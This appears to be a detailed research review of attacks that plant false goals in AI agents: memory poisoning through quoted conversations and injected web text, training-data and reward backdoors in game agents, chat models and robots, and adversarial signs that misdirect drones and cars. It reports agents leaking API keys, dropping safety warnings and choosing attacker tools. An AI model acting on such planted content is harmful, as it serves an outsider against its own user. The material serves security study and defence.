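During or after a conversation, an assistant with persistent memory uses a language model to pick out what seems worth keeping. The system stores the result as separate facts, linked notes, a summary or the original text, depending on its design. When the user later asks for something, the system retrieves the entries closest in meaning to the request and adds them to the text the model reads. The model then uses them to decide what to do, usually without seeing the conversation they came from.

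*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a memory entry can originate. A message may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. The developer may have given the agent a standing instruction to save anything useful. Many agents summarise a conversation when it ends or grows too long, and some turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Only the first of these fixes the entry's content. In the other three, the model decides what to keep, so an outsider can shape an agent's memory without asking it to remember anything.

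During extraction, an assistant can lose track of whose statement it is recording, because the user's messages, web pages and tool results all sit in one stretch of text. Dash and colleagues point out that models cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from. Summarising makes this worse, since the words that identify a speaker are easy to cut. "Ana's assistant reports that Ana prefers trains" may become "user prefers trains". Retrieving the shortened entry later does not restore Ana's name, and nothing in the entry shows that the preference is someone else's.

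Memory systems can correctly record whose preference it is in simple cases. *HabitusMem* (2026) includes ten pairs of conversations in which the user buys something, such as jasmine tea, for themselves in one version and as a birthday gift for a sister in the other. Two memory writers recorded the sister as the recipient in all ten gift versions. But the user was speaking directly in these conversations, and named the recipient in the same sentence as the gift.

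### The Role Grounding Attack

In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which an agent reads a conversation that someone else has quoted. Some agents now use social platforms to exchange advice about which tools work well. In the Role Grounding Attack, the attacker's agent publishes a post recommending a tool and quotes a conversation in which its owner expresses a preference for it. The quotation identifies the owner only as "user". The victim's agent reads the post and records in its memory that its own user prefers the tool.

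The post need not contain any lies. It carries its publisher's name and explains that the conversation took place between the publisher and its owner. The attack relies on the word "user", which, like "I", refers to different people in different contexts. Bu and colleagues write a preference as a pair

p = (v, r)

where v is what someone prefers and r is the role of the person expressing it. A grounding function ρ assigns each role to a particular person or agent. If ω(a) is the person whom agent a serves, then in a's own conversations

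ρ(user) = ω(a)

In a conversation quoted from the attacker's agent, "user" means the person that agent works for. If the victim's agent takes "user" to mean the victim, as it would in its own conversations, the attack corrupts its memory by making it record an outsider's preference as the victim's.

To cause this, the attacker attributes the preference to the publishing agent's owner instead of the agent. The attacker then puts the preference inside the quoted conversation, so that a reader has to combine the label in the quotation with the explanation outside it to work out who "user" is.

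Bu and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated platform with five memory systems and six language models. The publisher's identity stayed attached to every post while the memory systems processed it. After reading the attacker's post, each agent handled 500 requests about jobs, housing, shopping, academic papers and weather. Each type of request came with ten tools that did much the same thing. In a check without an attacker, no tool received more than 32% of the requests of any one type.

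One version of the attack succeeded if the agent chose the attacker's tool. The other also required the agent to pass the tool private information, such as an API key, which works like a password for a paid service. In this version, the quoted owner also said they preferred more accurate results, and the tool's description presented the private information as a way to get them. The average success rate was 92.37% for tool choice and 69.57% for privacy leakage. The table gives the average over the six models for each memory system, and the result for the most resistant model.

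| Memory system | Tool choice, average | Tool choice, lowest | Privacy leakage, average | Privacy leakage, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 80.0% | 47.2% |
| MemOS | 97.9% | 96.8% | 64.3% | 18.2% |
| A-MEM | 94.0% | 87.2% | 67.9% | 35.6% |
| LangMem | 93.2% | 86.0% | 70.9% | 36.8% |
| Hindsight | 78.1% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 50.0% |

Privacy leakage depended heavily on the model. It averaged about 43% with the two GPT models and 83% with the other four. Leakage was lowest, at 18.15%, for MemOS with GPT-5.6-Luna. In the tool-choice test, the same combination chose the attacker's tool 96.8% of the time. The planted preference therefore probably reached the model, which then usually withheld the private information.

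In nine of the ten combinations with a GPT model, the agent chose the attacker's tool more often when the attacker advertised it with exaggerated claims and disparaged its competitors than when the attack made a preference for it seem to come from the user. But the advertising never got private information out of either GPT model, while the attack sometimes did.

### Where the attribution goes wrong

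Bu and colleagues followed 125 attack posts through three of the memory systems. In Mem0, 78% of the stored entries attributed the preference to the victim's user and did not mention the attacker. The figure was 76% in A-MEM and 99% in Hindsight.

They then told each system to label every entry as belonging to "my owner" or "other". Mem0 assigned 92.4% of the attacker's entries to its own user, and A-MEM and Hindsight assigned all of them. This suggests that the systems had misidentified the speaker. If they had identified the speaker correctly and only left out the name, the labels would have been correct.

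Retrieval could make the error worse. About 18% of Mem0's entries named the right owner, but none of these came up when the agent searched its memory for later tasks. In Hindsight, by contrast, correct entries made up 1% of what it stored and 25% of what it retrieved.

Removing either part of the attack made it much less effective. Mem0 attributed 18.30% of entries correctly under the full attack, 92.38% when the post no longer separated the preference from its publisher, and 95.24% when the post no longer quoted a conversation.

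Formats other than a quoted chat can work too. Bu and colleagues also tried a task brief, a report of the owner's feedback and an excerpt from the owner's notes. With one DeepSeek model, agents chose the attacker's tool between 51% and 100% of the time, depending on the format and memory system.

### Why this is a misinferred goal

The post tells the reader only to consider a recommendation. The victim's agent still tries to serve its own user but has a false belief about what that user wants. In the household example, the equivalent would be a robot that reads a neighbour's message, "I always recycle my post", and concludes that this is its owner's habit.

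The strongest evidence for this reading comes from the entries that named the right owner. When A-MEM retrieved an entry that attributed the preference to the attacker's side, the agent chose the attacker's tool 9.12% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten tools. When the entry attributed the preference to the agent's own user, the agent chose that tool 95.63% of the time. With Hindsight, the rates were 8.48% and 92.68%. If the post had worked as a command, the owner's identity should have mattered much less. The gap is very large, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because entries that kept the owner's name might have differed in other ways.

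The follow-up test with the ordinary letter cannot by itself show whether the agent stored a preference or a command, because the agent will keep following either one after the post is gone. To tell them apart, a tester can correct the owner's name in the stored entry and repeat the task. An agent with a misinferred goal should then stop favouring the tool.

Choosing among ten similar tools is a narrow goal and an easy one to change. One post supplied all of the agent's evidence about which tool its user liked, so the attacker share on that question was 100%. A user who had already named a favourite tool would probably be harder to misrepresent. The privacy attack also needed a misleading tool description, so misattribution explains only part of its success.

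### A planted preference that affects unrelated answers

Some preferences affect far more than the choice of a tool. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested whether a web page could make an assistant believe that its user disliked warnings. The user asked for a two-line summary of a news article, and the article contained one line addressed to AI assistants. The assistant then wrote its own memory notes and used them in a later session to answer questions about everyday decisions in areas such as health, money and safety.

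| Model | Saved a preference for brevity | Change in answers missing critical information | Value-dependent choices made for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | +71 points | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | +77 points | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 65% | +23 points | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | 0 points | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | −1 point | 0% |

The third column compares answers after the altered article with answers after the same article without the added line. In one case, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning" and did not mention the danger of carbon monoxide. Nearly all answers with such omissions gave no sign that anything was missing. The last column covers questions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With neutral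 memory, the models almost never chose for the user without explaining the trade-off.

This attack begins as a hijacked command, because the assistant follows an instruction that an outsider wrote. It becomes a misinferred goal when the assistant records that instruction as its user's preference.

GLM-5.3 Flash also made a milder version of the mistake without an attacker. In 45% of the control sessions, it recorded the user's request for a two-line summary as a lasting preference for brevity. Its 65% in the table therefore overstates the effect of the planted line. A note that the user wants no warnings is better evidence of that effect, and this model wrote one in 56% of the attacked sessions and none of the controls.

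The problem varies between models and is not inevitable. Claude Haiku 5.5 also wrote notes about its users but never saved the planted preference.

### Which memory designs are more exposed?

An agent that stores and retrieves information readily gives an attacker more opportunities. Dash and colleagues showed this with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks hidden in emails, files, web pages and other material. They compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same language model. Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw looks in its memory only when it decides to search.

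On average, attacks got harmful content into OpenClaw's memory 34.25% of the time and into Hermes's 66.67% of the time. Once stored, it influenced a later session in 17.40% of cases for OpenClaw and 64.70% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

OpenClaw and Hermes differed most on false statements that looked like ordinary facts and contained no instruction. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of these and Hermes stored 64.50%. Like planted preferences, these attacks contain no wording that marks them as hostile.

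The rates vary with the attack and the setup. *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, another 2026 study of agents that read outside material, found a much higher average storage rate for OpenClaw (73.7%), and 66.9% for Claude Code.

Systems that rewrite information before storing it offer some protection. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to agents with five memory designs. About 98% of the attacks reached memory, and about 60% changed the agent's behaviour when the user later made a relevant request. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, the two designs that rewrite incoming content, ever failed to store an attack. ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past tasks instead of established facts, was also the least likely to act on them. Many of these attacks planted false facts, such as a colleague's new email address,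 which would mislead an agent without changing its view of what the user wants.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 1,227 cases, some of which targeted preferences. Without defences, the planted entries produced the attacker's intended response 62.55% of the time on average across ten models. Systems that kept the original text were the most vulnerable, and those that split it into separate facts were the least. Content from tools and other agents did more damage than content from user messages.

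The attacks that Gao and colleagues tested worked more often when the harm was less visible as the entries were stored. A single openly harmful entry worked 45.37% of the time, several innocent-looking entries that became harmful in combination worked 51.73%, and entries that mattered only in a particular later situation worked 76.72%.

Attackers can also adapt to rewriting. A different paper with the same main title, *MemPoison* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes an attack that links a trigger and a false claim in a single statement, so the memory system is unlikely to separate them. The trigger resembles a proper name because summaries tend to preserve names exactly. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues also point to workplace assistants that keep one memory for a whole team. There, a colleague's message can influence what the assistant does for everyone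 else, and a note about "the user" may not identify anyone.

### What happens over many later tasks

In most of these studies, the agent's task is closely related to the planted entry. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison of memory designs, tests each agent over a long series of tasks. The attacker only adds text to one tool result, usually in the first session. The benchmark has 155 such series, involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages.

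The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna. "Affected" means the agent carried out the attacker's aim in a later task. An optimised attack is one that another language model repeatedly revised to suit the memory system. The last column comes from a separate test with mixed task types, in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Basic attack stored | Later tasks affected, basic attack | Later tasks affected, optimised attack | Later tasks affected, well-filled memory |
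|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |

Storage rates were nearly the same for four of the five systems, so they do not explain the differences in later behaviour. Retrieval explains more of these differences. With the basic attack, A-MEM retrieved planted content in about 90% of later tasks, but Graphiti did so in only 33%. Graphiti may store a whole session yet retrieve only facts about how people and things are related, which can leave out the planted text.

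The low figures for well-filled memory suggest that a long-standing user is harder to misrepresent, because the planted entry competes with many others. Some danger remains, however. With Memora, the attack affected only about one task in twenty, but it affected at least one later task in 45% of the series.

Planted content also spread within memory. An agent that acted on a planted entry could record what it had done, and the new entry would support the old one. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make the attacker's aim look like an established practice. The robot with the planted letters would make the same error if it put a letter in the recycling itself and later counted that letter as evidence of its owner's wishes.

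Mem0 was among the less exposed designs here but the most exposed to the Role Grounding Attack, probably because it extracts facts about people. This filters out some planted instructions, but a quoted preference is the kind of information Mem0 is designed to extract. The two experiments also measured different things, since Bu and colleagues tested only requests for which the planted tool was relevant. A developer therefore cannot take resistance to planted instructions as evidence of resistance to misattributed preferences.

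### Attempts outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that real businesses were trying to promote themselves by planting recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. Its security researchers examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. Free software had made the technique easy to copy.

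The usual method was a button for summarising a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. An assistant that complied would give the company an advantage whenever the subject came up again.

In this misattribution, unlike in the Role Grounding Attack, the company's words arrive as if the user had typed them. A provenance record that included only the channel would therefore list the user as the source. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, the record correctly listed the attacker's agent as the source, but the memory system misread the quotation inside the post.

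Microsoft counted attempts but did not count how many changed an assistant's memory or recommendations. It also did not report how many links it examined, so the 50 attempts cannot show how common the practice was. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft's examples of serious harm, such as a business losing its reserves on biased investment advice, were hypothetical.

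Later coverage has added more about how the mechanism works than about how often it occurs. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a fact and relies on it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

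## Can a goal be planted in training and triggered by the environment?

A backdoor is harder to find than a false preference in an assistant's memory, which a user can read and delete. It is stored in the model's weights, which nobody can read as text, and it affects behaviour only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have planted backdoors in game-playing agents, chat models and robots. In some cases, an ordinary object on a table makes a robot abandon its task and pursue another. Most of these attacks are only indirect evidence about goal disambiguation, because they plant behaviour in training and do not change what a system infers in use.

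### Two acts, often far apart

A contractor could supply training demonstrations in which the household robot usually keeps the letters, but recycles them in the few where a red umbrella stands in the hall. Months later, a visitor could trigger the recycling by leaving a red umbrella in a customer's hall. The attack does not require the contractor to enter the house or the visitor to have access to the robot's software.

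Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, write the attacker's objective as two conditions. Let f be the trained model, x an ordinary input, y the correct output, and x ⊕ τ the same input with the trigger τ added. If the attacker wants the output y*, the conditions are

- P( f(x) ≠ y ) ≤ σ
- P( f(x ⊕ τ) = y* ) ≥ γ

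Here σ is the highest error rate the attacker will tolerate on ordinary inputs, and γ is the lowest acceptable success rate when the trigger is present.

Ordinary tests check only the first condition, which a successful attacker has already met. If the trigger appears by chance in one test scene in 10,000, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of never encountering it. Even if it appears, a robot that fails a tenth of its tasks anyway will have failed about 100 other tests, so the developer is unlikely to notice one more.

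In CoinRun, the training data fitted two goals. Here, the contractor's demonstrations distinguish "keep the letters" from "keep the letters unless there is a red umbrella", and the robot learns the second. The ambiguity is only in the developer's tests, which fit both goals.

### Backdoors in game-playing agents

Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, planted backdoors in agents learning Atari games by making tiny changes to some of their training images, without altering their rewards or actions. Each training step updates the network's parameters to improve its play. The attacker adjusts the images so that the same update also makes a chosen action more likely in a chosen situation.

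In the game Seaquest, agents trained without the attack almost never moved left in the target situation (0.10% of the time). The attack altered a quarter of the training images, changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Agents trained with the attack moved left in that situation 77.36% of the time. The average score fell from about 1,700 to 1,130, so this backdoor was not fully hidden. The situation itself was the trigger, so the attacker would not have to place anything in the environment.

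In another experiment, the trigger was a faint pattern of lines over a quarter of the screen. With 5% of the training data poisoned, agents playing the simpler game Breakout took the attacker's action 97% to 99.5% of the time when the pattern appeared. However, the attacker needed access to the agent's parameters. Images prepared using one agent did not work against another, even when all the training data was poisoned.

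Other attacks change the rewards as well. When the trigger was present, an early attack called TrojDRL gave the agent +1 for taking the attacker's action and −1 for any other. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that such fixed rewards fail in some tasks. Suppose an agent values a reward one step away at 0.9 of the same reward now. With the trigger present, the ordinary action leads to a situation worth 10 and the attacker's action leads to one worth nothing. The ordinary action is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the attacker's action only 1, so the agent ignores the trigger. Larger fixed rewards don't solve the problem in general, because the agent may take detours to collect them and perform worse at its normal task.

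SleeperNets instead adjusts the reward to cancel out the future. When the trigger is present, the agent receives

r = 1[a = a*] − 0.9 · V(next)

The first term is 1 if the agent takes the attacker's action a* and 0 otherwise, and V(next) is the value of the situation that follows. In the example, the ordinary action is now worth 0 − 9 + 9 = 0 and the attacker's action is still worth 1. A second adjustment keeps the value of ordinary situations unchanged. The best policy in the corrupted training therefore always takes the attacker's action when the trigger is present and otherwise plays normally.

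In practice, the attacker estimates these values from completed episodes. Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack in six environments, including simulated driving, robot navigation and stock trading. It succeeded more often than earlier attacks while poisoning less than 0.05% of the agent's observations. But the attacker has to break into the computer where the agent is training, which few outsiders could do.

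The altered rewards can also stand out, as the −9 in the example would in a game whose rewards never go below −1. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents an attack that manipulates actions as well as rewards during training, so it can guarantee success while keeping rewards within the task's normal range.

### A secret word in human feedback

An attacker can tamper with a chat model's training with less access, since developers often pay many people to compare answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) consider a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. They simulated this by altering an existing comparison dataset.

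When 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) were corrupted, the smaller of two reward models preferred the safer answer 42.5% of the time in the presence of the secret word, down from 73.3%. With 5% corrupted, it preferred the safer answer 28.2% of the time. Accuracy without the word stayed at about 74%.

Changing the final language model took about ten times as much false feedback. The backdoor appeared in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters when the attacker corrupted 5% of the comparisons. Corrupting 3% was enough if the model trained for twice as long or the attacker targeted only one harmful topic.

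One likely reason for the difference is that the attacker labels answers only while the reward model is being trained. In the next stage the language model writes its own answers, and training can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model produces one. This backdoor also had to work on any harmful request, whereas Wu, Wang and colleagues needed only 1% false preferences to make a language model give one particular answer. Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker, and even that figure depends on developers reusing the attacker's prompts in both stages and not checking the labels.

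Language-model agents that learn from demonstrations may be easier to backdoor. In one web experiment in *Malice in Agentland*, with 5% of the training data poisoned, a meaningful trigger worked 98.2% of the time, while a random string of 100 tokens worked only 8.4% of the time. An attacker may therefore do better with a trigger that fits its surroundings. Such a trigger is also harder to notice.

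### Three ways to misdirect a robot

Vision-language-action (VLA) models control robots from camera images and written instructions. At each step, the model outputs seven numbers that set how an arm moves and turns and whether its gripper closes. Most backdoor studies of these models use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Attackers can mislead these robots without access to training, but a backdoor lets them train a new behavior into the model in advance.

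*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who trains a model for a customer. The attacker first alters the part of the model that processes images, so that a scene with the trigger produces very different internal features from the same scene without it. They then freeze that part and train the rest on clean data. When the trigger appears, the rest of the model receives features unlike any it has learned to handle. The robot arm starts normally, then drifts off course and fails.

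*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes BackdoorVLA, an attack that teaches a robot a particular sequence of movements. The attacker places an object in some of the training scenes, adds a phrase to the instruction and replaces the correct movements with that sequence. On a physical arm, a blue cube and the phrase together could make the robot put a piece of fried chicken on a plate when it should have thrown it away.

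The goal-oriented backdoor attack (GoBA) of Zhou, Xiao and colleagues needs only poisoned demonstrations and a physical object as the trigger. They added demonstrations in which a robot arm ignores its instruction, picks up a box with a toxic warning label and puts it on the right side of the table. The attacker does not need to know which model the developer will train.

| Attack | Training data poisoned | Trigger | Test | What counts as success | Success rate |
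|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | No set rate, as attacker runs the training | Block of pixels, red mug or red stick | Simulation | Robot fails its task | 96.1–98.3% |
| BackdoorVLA | 4% | Popcorn container and phrase | Simulation | Robot performs the chosen movements | 58.4% |
| BackdoorVLA | 4% | Blue cube and phrase | Physical arm | Robot performs the chosen movements | 50% |
| GoBA on OpenVLA | 10% | Box with warning label | Simulation | Robot moves the box to the chosen place | 58.4% |
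| GoBA on π0 | 10% | Box with warning label | Simulation | Robot moves the box to the chosen place | 97.0% |

The success rates are not directly comparable, because making a robot fail is much easier than making it complete a different task. BadVLA's score also falls if the robot gets worse at its normal work.

BackdoorVLA depends partly on the wording of the instruction, which someone who controls only the environment cannot change. In simulation, a trigger phrase alone worked 66.7% of the time. A trigger object alone, the relevant case for an attack through the environment, worked 46.2% of the time. Using both worked less often than the phrase alone, possibly because the two triggers interfered with each other in training.

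GoBA's success rate is lower on OpenVLA mostly because the robot often starts the attacker's task but fails to finish it. The robot moved the box to the right place in 58.4% of trials and touched or picked it up without finishing in about 37%, so the trigger redirected it in about 96% of trials. When the trigger was a knife, which is hard to grip, the robot completed the attacker's task in only 25.6% of trials but tried and failed in another 59%.

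*BEAT* applies the same idea to agents that use a vision-language model to plan. When a trigger object comes into view, the agent begins to follow the attacker's multi-step plan and persists with it. Objects are harder to use as triggers than words because their appearance changes with lighting and camera angle.

### Does the trigger change the robot's goal?

BadVLA produces something close to a perception error. The instruction is intact, but the altered image processing leaves the robot unable to act on what the camera shows. BackdoorVLA is more like a hijacked command the attacker has stored in the weights. Li and colleagues scored whether the robot reproduced a set sequence, which does not show whether it was pursuing an outcome. A tester could check this by moving the chicken while the arm was reaching for it and seeing whether the arm followed.

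GoBA looks most like a planted goal. In one run with a packet of cookies as the trigger, the arm dropped the packet and tried again. When the model processed the word "soup", it attended to the cookies instead of the soup.

Other results suggest that the robot learned something narrower than a general goal. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues reduced the poisoned share to 1%, which left half of the tasks without a poisoned demonstration. The trigger then produced the attacker's behaviour only in tasks that had one. A robot with a general goal of moving the object should have pursued it whatever its instruction. Placing two extra packets of cookies in the scene also cut the success rate from 62.3% to 27.2%. The arm often picked up the right packet and then stopped, perhaps because another one nearby made it look as if the packet was still on the table. The robot seems to have learned a flexible habit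 for each task, something between replaying movements and having a new goal.

All three backdoor attacks bypass the robot's inference about what its user wants rather than corrupt it. The robot's evidence stays the same, since the instruction still asks for the soup, but the trigger makes the robot act against that instruction. Without the trigger, the robot should return to its normal task, whereas the robot that misread three planted letters would go on throwing letters away.

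The poisoned reward model is different because it estimates what people prefer. When the secret word is present, it wrongly estimates that they prefer harmful answers, and the attacker can switch this error on and off. In principle, poisoned training could do the same to a robot that infers its owner's wishes from a room, teaching it that a red umbrella means the owner wants letters thrown out. If the robot then saved that conclusion to memory, the misinferred goal would remain after the umbrella was gone. None of these experiments tested such an attack.

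### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Developers often start with a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it on their own data. A backdoor in a widely shared model could reach many robots if it survived fine-tuning. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes a similar risk in reinforcement learning, where developers reuse third-party components without changing them.

The evidence conflicts on whether BadVLA's backdoor survives further fine-tuning. *BadVLA* reports that after fine-tuning on new tasks, the trigger still worked 91% to 98% of the time on average. But in *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted the same backdoor in a base model, fine-tuned the model on clean LIBERO data, and found a success rate of only 31.7%. The two experiments used different starting models and training procedures, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

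Zhou, Wei and colleagues then designed INFUSE, a method for planting a backdoor meant to survive clean fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce movements. INFUSE trains the backdoor only into the stable parts and freezes the rest. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 95.3% of the time on LIBERO, compared with 42.2% when they trained it into the whole model and 10.8% when they trained it into the parts that change most.

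On a physical arm, INFUSE's success rate was 79.8%, where success again meant that the robot failed its task. But the robot was unreliable even without the trigger, a blue mug. It completed 28.3% of its tasks when the mug was absent and about 5% when it was present. The poisoned training included specific target actions, but the success rate didn't measure whether the robot performed them. INFUSE therefore shows that a disruptive trigger can survive fine-tuning, but not that a planted goal like GoBA's would.

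### Finding the trigger or the poisoned data

Simple defences against backdoors in robots have mostly failed. Heavy image compression lowered the INFUSE backdoor's success rate on LIBERO only from 95.3% to 87.5%, and visual noise lowered it to 91.5%. A trigger that is a whole object remains recognisable in a poor image. Resetting a fifth of the model's modules to try to remove the backdoor still left a success rate of 90.4%.

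Li and colleagues also used a language model to screen instructions for BackdoorVLA's trigger phrase, which lowered the attack's success rate on OpenVLA from 75.4% to 54.7%. Adding a protective text to every instruction stopped the attack completely but also kept the robot from completing any normal task. Neither method would help much against a trigger that is only an object. Searching the room for suspicious objects has limits too, because the trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is a particular state of the robot itself.

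Checking the training data is more promising, though poisoned examples can be hard to spot by content alone. Developers collect harmful requests to teach chat models to refuse them, so a poisoned request does not look out of place. Rando and Tramèr suggest that one annotator could write the request and another could rank the answers. A dishonest annotator could not then supply both the secret word and the false label.

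Zhou, Xiao and colleagues tried to detect poisoned robot demonstrations by grouping them according to where the arm finished. This identified every poisoned demonstration, and discarded no clean ones, when the poisoned demonstrations put the cookies in an unusual place. It caught none when the arm put the cookies in the basket where the soup belonged. That version of the backdoor worked 60.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the version that also changed the location, so an adaptive attacker could avoid the filter with almost no drop in success rate.

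## What can someone who controls a robot's surroundings make it do?

A printed sign can misdirect a robot that uses a language model to plan and, unlike a backdoor, requires no tampering with the robot's training. In experiments, signs have led models to order a vehicle toward an obstacle and to land a drone on a dangerous roof, and false reports about a room have led robots to handle the wrong object. Nearly all of these attacks left the robot's evidence about what its user wants intact. An attacker could target that evidence more directly if the robot infers a person's goal from their movements, but the experimental support for this is much more limited.

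### Who can alter what?

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 attacks on robots that rely on large pretrained models, and 61 defences. It classifies attacks by the first part of the system they corrupt, because very different attacks can end in the same wrong movement. Five of its twelve categories matter most here. The second column of the table is an inference from the paper's definitions.

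| What the attacker alters | Who could do it | What it reaches first | Attacks in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, labels or screens that the robot reads correctly | Anyone who can put text in the camera's view | The planner, as information about the scene | 10 |
| Light, surface patterns or sounds that distort a sensor's signal | Someone near the robot | Raw sensor data | 29 |
| Speech or text in the channel for user commands | Anyone the robot accepts as its user | The task itself | 15 |
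| Reported positions, object properties or results of actions | Someone who has compromised a sensing or mapping component | The planner's description of the world | 4 |
| Messages from another robot | Someone who controls a teammate | Shared plans or memory | 4 |

An attack can count in more than one row, and the numbers reflect how much researchers have studied each kind of attack, not how dangerous it is. Speech is hard to classify because an order from the owner belongs to the command channel, while the same words from a radio are only part of the scene. A robot that cannot tell voices apart treats both as the owner's orders.

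The planted letters and the broken vase from earlier sections fit the first row best, because the robot saw them correctly. But the examples Liu, Guo and colleagues give for this category are signs, labels, screens and objects that resemble instructions. They do not discuss ordinary objects arranged to give a false impression of the owner's wishes.

### What is a sign allowed to change?

Better vision will not stop the attack if the camera has already read the sign correctly. The outcome then depends on how much the sign is allowed to change what the robot does, which Liu, Guo and colleagues call semantic authority. For example, a "wet floor" notice should be able to change the robot's route but not its destination.

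*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot taking medicine to Station 101. On the way, it sees a notice saying that the station has closed and packages should go to Station 103. The notice could be genuine, outdated or planted, and the wording would be the same in each case, so a filter for malicious wording could not tell a planted notice from a genuine one.

Ignoring all written text would make many robots useless, and would especially limit one that learns preferences. The household robot's owner might leave a note on the hall table asking it to keep the letters. That note should change the robot's estimate of its goal, but an identical note from a visitor should not, so the robot needs to know who wrote the note as well as what it means.

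### How CHAI designs a sign

Showing a robot a written order is not always enough. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, found that a one-word sign failed to move a simulated driving system in one set of colours but succeeded in another, so they built a method that searches for effective wording and colours together.

In the first stage, a language model is given the robot's task and the standing instructions for the robot's own model, and it proposes short phrases. Burbano and colleagues assume these instructions have leaked or appear in product documentation. A program pastes each phrase into several pictures of the scene, shows them to the robot's model and reports back which phrases worked. This produces a list of up to ten candidates.

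The second stage samples combinations of phrase, letter colour and, in most tasks, background colour. It keeps the combinations that work on the most pictures and samples similar combinations more often. The attacker sees only the target model's answers, never its internal parameters. Because one sign has to work across many pictures, the attacker does not need to predict the exact camera view.

Burbano and colleagues tried the method on three tasks with two models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's chosen answer on pictures the search had not used.

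| Task | Attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency drone landing | Choose the crowded roof over the empty one | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | Take a chosen action, such as driving on when the car should brake | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking from a drone | Mistake a civilian car for the police car it is looking for | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

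The paper's conclusion gives a top success rate of 93%, which matches the 92.5% that InternVL reached on tracking pictures used in the search. The introduction gives 95.5%, but none of the detailed results are that high. InternVL's results look less dramatic because it also made errors without a sign. In the driving task, the sign made it give the attacker's answer only 18 percentage points more often.

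A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. For drone landing with GPT-4o, signs with good colours but poorly chosen words worked 6.3% of the time, and signs with good words in plain black and white worked 25.5% of the time. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and mixed Spanish and English also worked in the driving task, so an attacker could choose a language that few bystanders read.

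Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, because a wrong answer does not always lead to a wrong action. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a sign on the roof with debris said that roof was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

Their test on a physical vehicle was more limited. They parked a second small robot car in front of the first, so that the right command was to stop, and put a printed sign either on the obstacle or beside it. They then took photos with the first car's camera in different positions and lighting.

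| Printed sign | GPT-4o ordered the car forward | InternVL ordered the car forward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the obstacle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the obstacle | 92.5% | 42.1% |

These figures count commands that the models gave in response to photos. They show that the attack still works despite printing, distortion and poor light, but not how often a moving car would crash. A car with a separate emergency brake might stop anyway. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

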